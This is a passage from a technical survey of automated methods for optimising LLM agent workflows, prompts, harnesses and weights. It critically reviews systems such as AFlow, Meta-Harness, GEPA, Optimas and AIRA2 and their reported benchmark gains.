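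Across the six test sets, AFlow averaged 80.3%, while the best hand-designed method averaged 76.0%. The reported 5.7% improvement is relative; the absolute difference is 4.3 percentage points. The best workflow depends on the model that runs it. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, a workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini. A separate search for GPT-4o-mini had found a workflow that scored 94.7% with that model. A builder who changes models after the search may need to search again.

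### Making each edit count

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a 20-round AFlow search cost about $44. Most later methods are designed to get more out of each round.

JudgeFlow looks for the faulty part of a workflow before editing it. It builds workflows from sequence, loop and condition blocks. After every failed run, a judge that can see the correct answer ranks the blocks from most to least responsible. Suppose the judge ranks a planning block, a search loop and a formatting block 2, 1, 3 on one failure, 1, 2, 3 on another and 3, 1, 2 on a third. The totals are 6, 4 and 8, so the next edit targets the search loop, which has the lowest total. Adding up the ranks should cancel some of the judge's individual mistakes, but it can't correct a judge that consistently blames the wrong block.

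Ma and colleagues report that JudgeFlow averaged 82.2% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 78.7% for AFlow. They do not state in their results table which data split produced these scores. MermaidFlow, which searches over graphs and uses rules to keep every candidate valid, reached 80.8%, so the judge is not the only way to improve on AFlow.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, treat the problem as one of sampling. They want to draw workflows from the distribution

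q(s) ∝ p(s) · exp(R(s)),

where p(s) is the probability that the language model would write workflow s unprompted by any scores, and R(s) is its validation accuracy. BayesFlow builds several workflows in parallel, one step at a time. After each step it completes every partial workflow in several ways and scores the results. It then copies the partial workflows whose completions did well and drops others. This gives an early warning about a bad first step, which a method that scores only finished workflows lacks.

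Yuan and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, this procedure converges on q. But q favors accurate workflows only weakly, because accuracy runs only from 0 to 1. If the model is equally likely to write two workflows, one with 70% accuracy is just 1.1 times as likely under q as one with 60%, and a perfect workflow is only 2.7 times as likely as one that always fails. The working system also adds AFlow-style edits, so the convergence proof no longer applies, and it returns the workflow with the highest validation accuracy. The reported gain of up to nine points over earlier methods on a mathematics benchmark therefore comes more from the search than from the convergence guarantee.

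Another way to save money is to predict scores. In *AgentSwift*, Li, Li and colleagues cite a cost of $60 to evaluate one simple agent on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. They trained a small language model to predict an agent's score from its design, so that only the most promising candidates need a real test. They had 220 scored designs and kept about 22 to test the predictor, a small sample for judging how well it works on unfamiliar designs. AgentSwift also searches over memory, planning and tools, which AFlow does not. Its average lead over the best rival on each of seven benchmarks is 8.34%, which is again a relative figure and comes to about five percentage points.

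### A new workflow for every query

ADAS and AFlow produce one workflow for a whole class of tasks. *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead searches while answering each query, using both graphs and code. The upper level of the search divides the query into subtasks and draws a graph of their dependencies. The lower level writes code for each subtask, and runs a small tree search if the subtask looks difficult enough. For the film question, finding the two birthplaces could be separate subtasks that run in parallel, followed by a comparison. If the code for a subtask keeps failing, the upper level redraws the graph but keeps any finished work.

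The division helps when the subtasks are fairly independent. If they are tightly connected, a failure in one forces repairs elsewhere, and the extra work of redrawing and rerunning can cancel out the savings. A live query has no stored answer to check against, so HierFlow checks that the code runs on made-up inputs and then relies on a judge to score its quality.

In *Learning to Compose for Cross-domain Agentic Workflow Generation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a suitable workflow at the first attempt. They collected more than 180 workflows, with records of where each succeeded and failed on coding, mathematics and reasoning tasks. Their system, CapFlow, leaves an open model's original weights unchanged and adds several small sets of weights, each intended to capture a reusable skill such as checking or combining answers. A small network selects which sets to apply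 based on the task, and the model then writes the workflow as code.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report that a single pass beats methods that refine a workflow for 20 rounds, including on kinds of task absent from training. Each new query therefore takes much less computation, but some of the work has moved to an earlier stage, when the training workflows were run to find out which ones worked. CapFlow can use only the operators it is given, so the need to invent new ones remains.

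### Searching the whole harness

A workflow search normally does not change the surrounding code, including the code that stores information and handles tool errors. For agents that take dozens of actions, that code may matter more than the order of the model calls. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the search rewrite all of it.

Their proposer is a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. After each test, the search program saves the candidate's code, scores and full execution traces in a folder. One evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens, far more than the model can read at once, so the agent searches the files and opens the ones it needs. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. No fixed rule determines which earlier candidate it improves. In one search, two candidates that combined code fixes with prompt changes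 both did worse than the original. The agent identified the shared prompt changes as the likely cause, tested the code fixes separately and eventually tried a safer addition, which produced the best candidate in that search.

Access to the traces made a large difference on text classification. On the selection set, the proposer's best candidate reached 41.3% when it could see only code and scores, 38.7% with written summaries added, and 56.7% with full traces. On test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE, a leading human design. Most of that lead came from one of the three datasets, which involves predicting criminal charges. On the chemistry dataset, the new harness scored two points lower than ACE. On nine new classification datasets, however, it averaged 73.1% against 70.2%.

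The evidence from the other two experiments is weaker. For olympiad mathematics, the search produced a method for retrieving solved examples that raised accuracy on 200 unseen problems by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, compared with 3.4 points for standard keyword retrieval. Lee, Nair and colleagues describe the five models in this test as held out, but they had used one of them to select the harness, so only four were new. On Terminal-Bench 2, they searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks. The new harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the stronger of its two starting points. That is a difference of one or two tasks, which could come entirely from selecting the harness that scored best on those tasks.

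*HarnessFlow*, from November 2026, keeps the coding agent and the files but adds a rule for choosing which harness to improve. The rule considers the five harnesses with the best validation scores and gives harness i the probability

P(i) = 0.65 · exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/τ) + 0.35 · (1 + dᵢ)⁻¹ / Σⱼ (1 + dⱼ)⁻¹,

where qᵢ is its score and dᵢ is the number of times the search has already refined it. If two harnesses have the same score, but one has had three refinements and the other none, the untouched one gets about 60% of the probability. The search sets τ to roughly one standard error of the scores, so differences that could easily be noise have only a modest effect. The coding agent can also borrow from a library of 21 ready-made modules.

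After 15 refinements per benchmark, HarnessFlow averaged 69.48% on the test sets of six benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini running the tasks. This was 10.89 points higher than the starting harnesses (58.59%) and 3.95 points higher than Meta-Harness (65.53%), which used the same coding agent and number of candidates.

The paper gives validation scores for two of the searches, so we can calculate how much they overstated the gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the score rose by 11.6 points on the selection set and 8.3 on the test set, an overstatement of 3.3 points. On TAU2-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the gains were 21.95 and 17.85 points, an overstatement of 4.1. Most of the improvement carried over to the test set in both cases, but the overstatement is about as large as HarnessFlow's average lead over Meta-Harness, so ranking the two methods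 by their selection scores would have been risky.

### Are explicit search rules still needed?

HarnessFlow tests its rule for choosing a harness by varying the balance between the rule's two parts, which are the harness's score and how little the search has refined it. On the test sets of three benchmarks, the usual mixture averaged 79.33%, compared with 73.93% for score alone and 73.65% for lack of refinement alone. Meta-Harness, which has no such rule, averaged 73.39% on the same benchmarks. Taken at face value, either part alone adds almost nothing over Meta-Harness, while the two together add more than five points.

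That is possible, since a search can fail either by refining one design for too long or by giving too little effort to each of many designs. The result could also be luck. The published error margins come from running each finished harness five times, so they don't show how much the result would change if the entire search ran again. With only 15 candidates, one good idea from the coding agent could decide the outcome. The lead over Meta-Harness also shrank when a stronger model ran the tasks, falling from 4.79 points to 1.87 on the three benchmarks where the developers tried GPT-5.4.

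Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, by contrast, leave nearly every decision to the agent. Their system, ReASearch, provides tools for testing candidates, editing them and analysing the results, along with a file for recording lessons. The agent decides what to test, when to repeat a test, when to return to an earlier version and when to stop. When choosing the final prompt, it can even pass over the one with the best validation score if it suspects that the score was due to luck. In their experiments, the agent rechecked promising results and abandoned unproductive branches, although no rule required it to.

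Li, Liu and colleagues compared ReASearch with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that has a fixed search procedure, and allowed both the same number of calls to the model under test. ReASearch scored higher on all four test sets, by between one and two points on three of them and by 53.3% to 42.2% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also did well at improving programs, such as ones that pack circles into a square, but these were scored on the same problem that the search was working on. That is reasonable when the aim is to solve one particular problem, but it doesn't measure how well a pipeline would handle new tasks. None of these experiments searched over agent workflows, so they are indirect evidence about this use.

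These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of removing the rules. ReASearch has both more freedom and better information than GEPA, because it can write programs to analyse its failures and keep notes over a long search. Meta-Harness's wins over older methods with explicit rules have the same problem, since its own experiments show how much the traces help. HarnessFlow's comparison of different balances between rules and freedom is the closest to a direct test, and it favours keeping a rule.

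Lee, Nair and colleagues expect the case for selection rules to weaken, because an agent that makes its own choices will improve as models improve. They say their approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. A fair test would run the same agent with and without a selection rule, repeat each search several times, and then repeat everything with a stronger agent. Until someone does that, keeping a simple rule seems sensible, because it takes almost no compute and the agent can still read every earlier candidate.

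## How does one final score tell each part what to change?

Once a search has picked a candidate to improve, it has to decide which part to change. Suppose the film pipeline answers "yes" when the two directors were born in different countries, and the evaluator returns a 0. The planner may have left out the second director's birthplace, the solver may have read a page about someone else with the same name, or the critic may have accepted a draft it should have returned. Any of these failures would produce the same 0. Working out what each part contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

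The standard solution in neural networks is to compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to any weight would change the final error. Calculus can give this gradient because every layer is a smooth function of numbers. The method doesn't work for a pipeline in which the planner passes words to the solver and the solver calls a search engine, because sentences and search results can't be differentiated.

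An alternative is hill climbing, which changes one step's prompt at a time. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, found this much slower than other approaches and no more effective. It can also miss changes that only help together. For example, a planner that adds the missing birthplace won't raise the score if the solver still stops after one search.

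### Learning from many combinations

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues developed MIPRO, the basis of the widely used optimiser MIPROv2. MIPRO changes the prompts for all the steps together and uses statistics to work out which changes helped.

1. Collect worked demonstrations for each step from runs that scored well, as DSPy does.
2. Ask a language model to write several instructions for each step, based on a summary of the data, a description of the pipeline and some demonstrations.
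3. Pick one instruction and one set of demonstrations for each step, and score this combination on a small batch of tasks.
4. Update a statistical model of which choices lead to high scores, use it to pick the next combination, and repeat. From time to time, test the leading combinations on the full training set.

Ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each of three steps give 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations. Bayesian optimisation, the method in step 4, avoids testing them all by comparing the good trials with the rest. If the planner's fourth instruction appears in six of the ten best trials but only five of the other 40, the search will try it more often.

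MIPRO did best on five of seven tasks. The advertised gain of up to 13% is in percentage points and comes from a version of HotpotQA with extra rules about the format of answers, where MIPRO scored 23.3% and a search over demonstrations alone scored 10.4%. On ordinary HotpotQA, demonstrations raised the score from 36.1% to about 46%, and adding instructions made almost no difference. MIPRO also writes all its instructions at the start, so if all ten of the planner's instructions do poorly in the trials, it can't write new ones.

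### Passing criticism backwards

*TextGrad* (2024) generates new feedback for each step as it works backward from the final answer, in the same order as backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks. It starts with a written criticism of the final answer, such as "The directors were born in different countries". A language model reviews how the last step produced that answer and writes feedback on the step's prompt and inputs. It then uses the feedback on the solver's draft to write feedback on the solver's prompt and on the plan, continuing back to the planner. Finally, a model rewrites each prompt using the feedback on it.

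A later paper, *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024), questions the analogy. It points out that TextGrad's feedback on one input to a step ignores the step's other inputs. If the solver had a good plan but misleading search results, feedback based only on the plan may attribute the search engine's mistake to the plan.

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained prompts on wrong answers. If written feedback worked like a gradient, this should have made the prompts worse, but accuracy did not fall significantly on any of three reasoning datasets. Melcer and colleagues think the prompts improved mainly through general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit. The results show that a higher score is weak evidence that the criticism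 was correct, though the tests could reliably detect only large effects. Because the experiments optimised a single prompt, they don't show how well criticism passes through several steps.

### Reflecting on traces

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses written feedback, but a language model revises a prompt based on the trace of the whole run. Each round has four steps.

1. Choose a candidate and run it on a few training tasks, saving the traces.
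2. Choose the pipeline step whose turn it is.
3. Show a language model that step's prompt, the traces, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as an error message. The model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the changed pipeline on the same tasks. If the score rises, add the new candidate to the pool and test it on the validation tasks.

GEPA takes the steps in turn and uses the language model to work out what the current one should do differently, whereas JudgeFlow identifies the step most to blame. If the fault lies in a different step, GEPA's new prompt will probably fail the check in step 4 and the round is wasted.

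GEPA keeps any candidate that scores best on at least one validation task, unless another candidate does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose candidate A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, B solves tasks 1 and 2, and C solves only task 4. GEPA drops B because A solves both of those tasks and task 3, and it keeps C because only C solves task 4. It then chooses where to start the next round in proportion to the number of tasks on which each remaining candidate is best, so A has a 75% chance and C has a 25% chance. A search that always started from the candidate with the best average score would never return to C, even though C's prompts may contain an instruction that would help A solve task 4.

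This rule accounts for about half of GEPA's gain in one experiment. GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small model, by 12.4 points across four benchmarks, but by only 6.1 points when it always started from the best candidate.

GEPA averaged 54.9% on test tasks across six benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model's weights. The "6%" in the abstract is this difference in percentage points. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points, TextGrad 6.1 and MIPROv2 5.6.

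GEPA's claim to need up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO is generous. It compares GRPO's 24,000 runs with the 678 that GEPA had used when it found its best prompt on IFBench, a test of following instructions. That prompt could be identified as the best only once the search had ended, after 3,593 runs, about a seventh of GRPO's total.

### A local reward for each part

All these methods test a change by running the whole pipeline. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate scoring function for each part, called a local reward function, to predict how useful that part's output will be to the rest of the pipeline. With a good local reward function for the planner, a search can compare many plans without running the solver or the critic.

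The local reward must be aligned with the final score. Let r(x, y) be the local reward for output y on input x, and let R be the final score. The reward is aligned if, for any two possible outputs y⁺ and y⁻ on the same input,

r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻],

where E is the average over repeated runs of the later steps. Only the order matters, so the local reward doesn't have to predict the final score itself.

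To see what happens without alignment, suppose a planner can either list the facts to look up or guess the answer, and its local reward measures how informative its output is.

| Planner's output | Local reward | Correct answers in 10 runs, original solver | Correct answers in 10 runs, improved solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts to look up | 0.6 | 7 | 7 |
| Guess at the answer | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

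The original solver tends to accept whatever the planner tells it. With this solver, a search that relies on the planner's local reward will teach the planner to guess, raising that reward from 0.6 to 0.8 while the pipeline's accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. Something similar happened in the HotpotQA pipeline with Opus as planner.

Optimas trains the local reward to avoid this. It samples two outputs from the planner for the same question, runs the later steps several times from each, and labels the output with the higher average score as the preferred one. In the example, that is the list. Training then minimises

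loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The rewards in the table differ by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.80. If training raises the difference to +2, the loss falls to 0.13. All the local rewards share one language model, which has a small separate output layer for each part.

An aligned reward can go out of date. In the last column of the table, the search has improved the solver so that it checks the planner's claims. The guess now gives the solver a useful lead, so a reward trained to prefer the list is wrong. Optimas therefore keeps updating the rewards as the pipeline changes.

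1. Choose a part at random.
2. Improve it using its local reward as the target. For a prompt, this means writing a few versions and keeping the one with the highest reward. For a model with trainable weights, it means reinforcement learning. For a choice of model or a numerical setting, it means sampling options, with higher-reward options more likely.
3. Run the whole pipeline on 20 validation tasks and keep the change only if the final score rises.
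4. After a successful change, collect a small batch of new output pairs and train the local rewards further, mixing in some older pairs.

Step 3 would probably catch the guessing planner, which would get about eight of the 20 tasks right instead of 14. A five-point drop in accuracy is only one task in 20, so chance could easily hide it.

Wu and colleagues measured alignment by checking how often the local rewards ranked two outputs correctly. They did so 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on coding. GPT-4o, used as a judge and given 20 examples, was correct 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about methods that ask a judge how well each step did, although the judges in LLMSelector and JudgeFlow have the advantage of seeing the correct answer.

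Choosing the setting with the highest local reward can be a mistake even when that reward is well aligned with the final score. On HotpotQA, the local reward was highest when the search tool returned five passages, but the final score was highest with ten. Choosing five would lower the final score by only half a point. Across the seven settings tested, the two measures rank four of the 21 possible pairs differently.

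### When does Optimas converge?

Wu and colleagues prove that training on enough pairs produces an aligned reward if the label errors follow a particular pattern. They also prove that the search converges under two further conditions. For each part, exactly one setting must be best given the settings of the others. For continuous settings such as weights, the region the search can reach from its starting point must also be closed and bounded, so that the settings can't grow without limit.

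The proof guarantees only a local optimum, because the search changes one part at a time. Suppose the planner writes paragraphs, the solver is set up to read paragraphs, and accuracy is 70%. Switching both to numbered lists would raise accuracy to 80%, but switching only one would lower it to 60%, so Optimas would stay at 70%.

Real pipelines also don't fully meet the proof's assumptions. The first condition fails if the best prompt has two equally good wordings. The proof also assumes that each update finds the best setting for its part, but in the experiments Optimas tried three prompts or took a few training steps. So although the proof explains why the method is reasonable, experiments have to show that it works.

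### How large are the gains?

The 11.92% average improvement over the best rival is the mean of the relative improvements on five systems: 14.3%, 1.8%, 22.1%, 12.4% and 9.0%. The table shows the underlying scores, where the best rival's score is the highest by any other method, including the unoptimised pipeline.

| Task and measure | Test tasks | Best other score | Optimas | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
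| Product recommendation, accuracy | 99 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 2.4 |
| Medical questions, accuracy | 500 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 1.2 |
| Biomedical search, rank of correct result | 96 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 9.1 |
| HotpotQA, word overlap with the answer | 100 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 5.6 |
| Coding, pass rate | 70 | 36.67 | 38.92 | 2.3 |

Two of the published percentages are gains over a score lower than the best alternative. The 14.3% for recommendation is relative to the unoptimised pipeline, although a reinforcement learning method scored slightly higher than that pipeline. The 9.0% for coding is relative to TextGrad, which scored lower than the unoptimised pipeline. Measured against the highest other score in each row, the average gain is 10.6%, or 4.1 points. On recommendation and coding, the lead is about two test tasks.

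The competing methods were also restricted. DSPy's optimiser, MIPRO, ran without worked demonstrations, which had produced most of its gains on HotpotQA in the earlier tests. On product recommendation, DSPy and TextGrad could change only the last step's prompt, while Optimas also trained the models in the first two steps. The results therefore combine the benefit of local rewards with the benefit of changing more parts of the pipeline. The coding pipeline is the cleanest comparison because it has only prompts to change, but it has the smallest test set.

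Optimas used about as many pipeline runs as its rivals, 710 on average against roughly 800, but it also needs time on graphics processors. *TextResNet* (2026) puts a typical Optimas run at six to eight hours on eight processors, or about $96 to $128 at its low rental estimate. The paper's own method, which sends written feedback to the relevant prompts and trains nothing, scored 46.2 on HotpotQA for about $20. Optimas scored only about 27 on the same budget. This comparison comes from a competitor and is harsh on Optimas, which was stopped after a fifth of its usual training. Still, for a builder with $20, a method that changes only prompts is probably the better starting point.

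### Training the models too

When a builder has access to the models' weights, a final score can train them directly. A common method for a single model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, extend it to pipelines under the name SysDPO. If a first model turns question x into an intermediate text y, and a second turns both into an answer z, the probability of the whole run is

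p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | x, y).

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term for each model. A single preference between two final answers can therefore train both models, without differentiating through the text, because the text of a recorded run is fixed. The credit assignment is crude, since training makes a good plan in a losing run less probable along with everything else in that run. Averaging this out takes many varied pairs. If the data contain only questions and final answers, a second version of SysDPO samples a few likely intermediate texts and adds up their probabilities. The formulation covers only workflows without loops.

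*AgentFactory*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), searches over weights and workflow together. In each round, a language model reads the results so far and writes a plan. A tuning stage then trains the chosen model on selected data, and a workflow stage writes the code. The search stops when the pipeline meets its targets for measures such as accuracy and cost, or after 20 rounds. On FinEval, a set of Chinese finance questions, changes to the workflow raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.7%, and training on financial data then raised it to 72.5%. The search later added mathematical training data, because many of the questions involve calculation, and accuracy reached 74.6%.

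With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, AgentFactory's reported lead over AFlow is 9.1% on average across eight benchmarks, 19.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 18.7% on FinEval. These figures are differences in percentage points. The published averages don't match the individual scores, which give an average lead of 10.1 points. With GPT-4o-mini as the main model, the lead is about five points on average, 7.5 on MedQA and 11.4 on FinEval. A large lead on specialised subjects would be expected, because AgentFactory's training data included the training portions of the benchmarks, whereas AFlow trained nothing. The paper doesn't mention a separate selection set, so it is hard to tell how much the scores overstate the gains.

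*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose after each test whether to rewrite the harness or train the model. The agent can in principle alternate between the two, but in the three published experiments it worked on the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training. On LawBench, where the task is to pick the right criminal charge from 191 options, accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with harness changes and then to 70.1% with training.

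The headline figures for SIA mix percentage points with relative percentages. The 25.1% improvement over the previous best on LawBench is a difference in points (70.1 − 45.0), equal to a relative gain of 56%. The 12.4% cut in running time for a graphics-processor program and the 20.4% gain in cleaning up genetic data are relative. The conference version, *SIA-W*, gives the gain from training on LawBench as 16 points instead of 20.1.

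The LawBench result is also not a held-out score, because the training reward came from running the model's programs on the test cases. Hebbar and colleagues go too far when they describe the gains from training as knowledge that no harness change could supply. On the genetic data, the improvement came from two lines of code that remove negative values and round the rest to whole numbers. A harness search could have added those lines, though this one didn't.

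### What moves when two parts change at once?

To find out whether two changes help each other, an experimenter needs four results: the original pipeline, each change alone, and both together.

| Experiment | Original | First part only | Second part only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysDPO, language model and image generator | 32% | 65% | 38% | 73% |
| SysDPO, two language models | 12.8% | 16.0% | 18.1% | 19.8% |
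| SIA on LawBench, harness and weights | 13.5% | 50.0% | not tested | 70.1% |

In the first experiment, the pipeline had to produce three images in which some quality gradually increases, such as a cat getting angrier, and the score was how often the order was right. Training one model alone gained 33 points and training the other alone gained 6. Training both gained 41, close to the sum of 39, so the changes were almost independent. In the second experiment, one model drafted an answer and the other refined it, and the score was how often a judge preferred the result to a reference answer. The separate gains add up to 8.5 points, but training both models gained only 7.0, perhaps because each learned to fix some of the same faults. Training the two models separately with ordinary DPO reached 16.6%, which is less than training just the second one on preferences for the whole pipeline. With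 193 test questions, these differences amount to a few answers.

Because that result is missing, we can't tell how much of SIA's last 20 points depended on the new harness. Training with the original harness might have achieved most of that gain.

Changing one part also alters the conditions under which the search tuned the other. A new harness gives the model inputs unlike those in its training, and a newly trained model may need a different harness. Old scores also become unreliable, because a harness the search rejected before training might be the best one afterwards. The size of these effects varies. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B kept about three quarters of the possible gain when Agrawal and colleagues moved them to GPT-4.1 Mini, but on HumanEval AFlow did better with a fresh search for the new model. Retesting the best few earlier harnesses after each round of training would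 take little compute and could show whether one of them is now the best.

Joint tuning carries a further risk if both searches use the same evaluator. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness may come to exploit the current model's quirks while the model adapts to those of the current harness. The pair can then score well together but do badly when either one changes.

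## How are many candidates searched in parallel?

Testing one candidate can take hours. On tasks that involve training machine-learning models, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time tests only 1 to 20 candidates a day. Several workers, each a process that creates and tests candidates, can test many more in parallel. How much this improves the final candidate depends largely on what information the workers share.

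In independent sampling, workers share no information. Each starts from the same prompt, and the search program picks the highest-scoring candidate at the end. In a tree search, a worker that refines an earlier candidate sees that candidate and the feedback on it. Scores from all the branches guide where the next worker goes, but workers usually don't see candidates from other branches. In evolution with a shared population, every finished candidate goes into a common store, and any worker may receive it as a parent or combine it with another candidate.

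Suppose one worker improves the film pipeline by telling the solver to search for each person separately, and another improves it by making the critic stricter. Independent sampling returns only one of these improvements. A tree search can refine either pipeline, but to combine the improvements it has to rediscover one on the other's branch. With a shared population, a third worker can merge the two pipelines directly.

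Independent workers also duplicate each other's work, so they try fewer distinct candidates than their number suggests. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents research problems taken from recent machine-learning papers. In all of the more than 20 runs it examined on one problem, the agents used the same basic recipe under different names.

### Start again or refine?

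A tree search must assign each free worker either to make a new attempt or to refine an old one. Many earlier methods fix the number of attempts in advance. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), which can add a new branch at any point in the tree, depending on the results so far. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score at random for each option based on those results and takes the option with the highest draw.

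In one version of AB-MCTS, scores run from 0 to 1 and each option has a Beta distribution with parameters

a = 0.5 + Σ r and b = 0.5 + Σ (1 − r),

where the sums cover the scores r that the option has produced. Say three new attempts at a programming problem pass 80%, 0% and 20% of the tests, and a refinement of the first passes 90%. The parameters for a new attempt are a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, with a mean of 0.375. For refinement they are a = 1.4 and b = 0.6, with a mean of 0.70. Refinement usually gets the higher draw, but a new attempt wins about 18% of the time. If refinement wins, the search picks one of the existing attempts and makes the same choice again below it. A long chain of refinements needs refinement to win at every level, so this version tends to produce wide, shallow trees.

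The random draws also suit parallel work, because a deterministic rule would give the same choice to every worker that becomes free before new scores arrive. With random draws, if ten workers become free in that time, about eight will refine and two will start again.

A second version treats each first attempt and its refinements as a family and estimates how much the families differ in quality. When they differ a lot, a new attempt is more likely to get a high draw, because it starts a family that might be much better than the existing ones.

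On competitive programming problems with the model DeepSeek-V3, AB-MCTS did about as well as repeated sampling up to 64 model calls and did better only beyond that.

AB-MCTS can also choose the model for each new branch. In Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, the search keeps a separate probability distribution for each model and uses Thompson sampling again, so it starts with a mix of models and gradually favours whichever does well on the problem. Sakana AI tested this on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with 250 model calls per puzzle. Repeated sampling with o4-mini solved 23%, AB-MCTS with the same model solved 27.5%, and AB-MCTS with two further models solved over 30%. In one case, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and the other two models used it as a starting point for a correct one.

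The gain from 23% to 27.5% is only five or six puzzles, and these figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the programs was right. When a simple rule had to choose two final answers, the three-model search solved 19.2%, so the rule missed more than a third of the solutions the search had found. Parallel search therefore still needs an evaluator that can recognise good candidates.

### Separate populations

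If all the workers draw parents from one population, an early leader's descendants can take it over. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, is designed to prevent this. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues say the system's database draws on two older ideas: islands, which are populations that evolve separately, and MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that the AlphaEvolve paper gives no further details, so open-source systems are a better guide to how such a database can work.

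*RankEvolve* (2026) gives each island a grid whose axes are a program's length and how much its text differs from the rest of the population. A new program joins its parent's island and enters the cell that matches its length and difference. It stays if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. A short program with a mediocre score can therefore survive until a better one enters the same cell. At regular intervals, the top programs on each island migrate to adjacent islands.

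Information spreads quickly within an island and slowly between islands. By default, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands. It picks the island's best program as the parent with probability 0.7 and otherwise explores. An island's best program migrates only to neighbouring islands, so if the islands form a ring, a good idea needs two migrations to reach them all. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts a language-model agent in charge of each island. The agent receives its own island's grid after every test, but receives the best programs from neighbouring islands only occasionally.

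*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared the grid with a simple rule that keeps the highest-scoring programs. The search beat AlphaEvolve's results on mathematical problems only when it used a grid, and a grid with irregular cells did best. A program computes these scores exactly, so noise in the evaluator can't explain the difference.

### A shared population without waiting

All workers in AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, share one population of candidates. The candidates are programs that train models for competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. These programs are not agent pipelines, but testing them is similarly slow. A central program runs the search.

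1. When a worker becomes free, the central program draws a parent from the population. With probability 15% it draws two parents for the worker to combine.
2. The worker, a language-model agent, edits the parent, runs experiments and fixes errors. It has its own graphics processor (GPU) and its own container, an isolated software environment, so a crash doesn't affect the other workers.
3. The worker submits its program, and the central program scores it in a separate container using labels that the worker can't see.
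4. The new candidate joins the population, and the worker gets its next task immediately.

Conventional evolution works in generations and waits for every member to finish before starting the next. If seven workers finished in one hour and the eighth took nine, AIRA2's limit for a single execution, the seven would each sit idle for eight hours, wasting 56 of the 72 available worker-hours. AIRA2 instead gives them new parents right away, but it has to choose those parents before the eighth worker's result is available.

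The search ranks the population from best (r = 1) to worst (r = N) and selects candidate i with probability

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (N − rⱼ + 1)^(1/T).

A lower temperature T favours the leaders more strongly. The experiments used T = 0.2, which raises each base to the fifth power. For a population of four, the weights add up to 1,300.

| Rank | Weight at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 1 |
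|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 78.8% | 40% |
| 2 | 3⁵ = 243 | 18.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2⁵ = 32 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 1⁵ = 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

The choice spreads over more candidates as the population grows, so it is less greedy than it looks. With 100 candidates, the best has a 5.8% chance of being chosen, and the top ten together have a 47% chance. The formula uses only the candidates' ranking, so it works whether a competition measures accuracy or prediction error. However, a tiny lead, which may be luck, counts as much as a large one.

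Like ADAS, AIRA2 can build on candidates that scored badly, and this helped in a competition to predict magnetic properties of molecules. One worker gave its model another quantity to predict, and the score fell. The next worker to refine that candidate read the logs and saw that training had stopped after 15 minutes, while the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and won a bronze medal. A later worker added a data-processing method from a much weaker candidate, and the combination eventually won gold.

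### What the shared population adds

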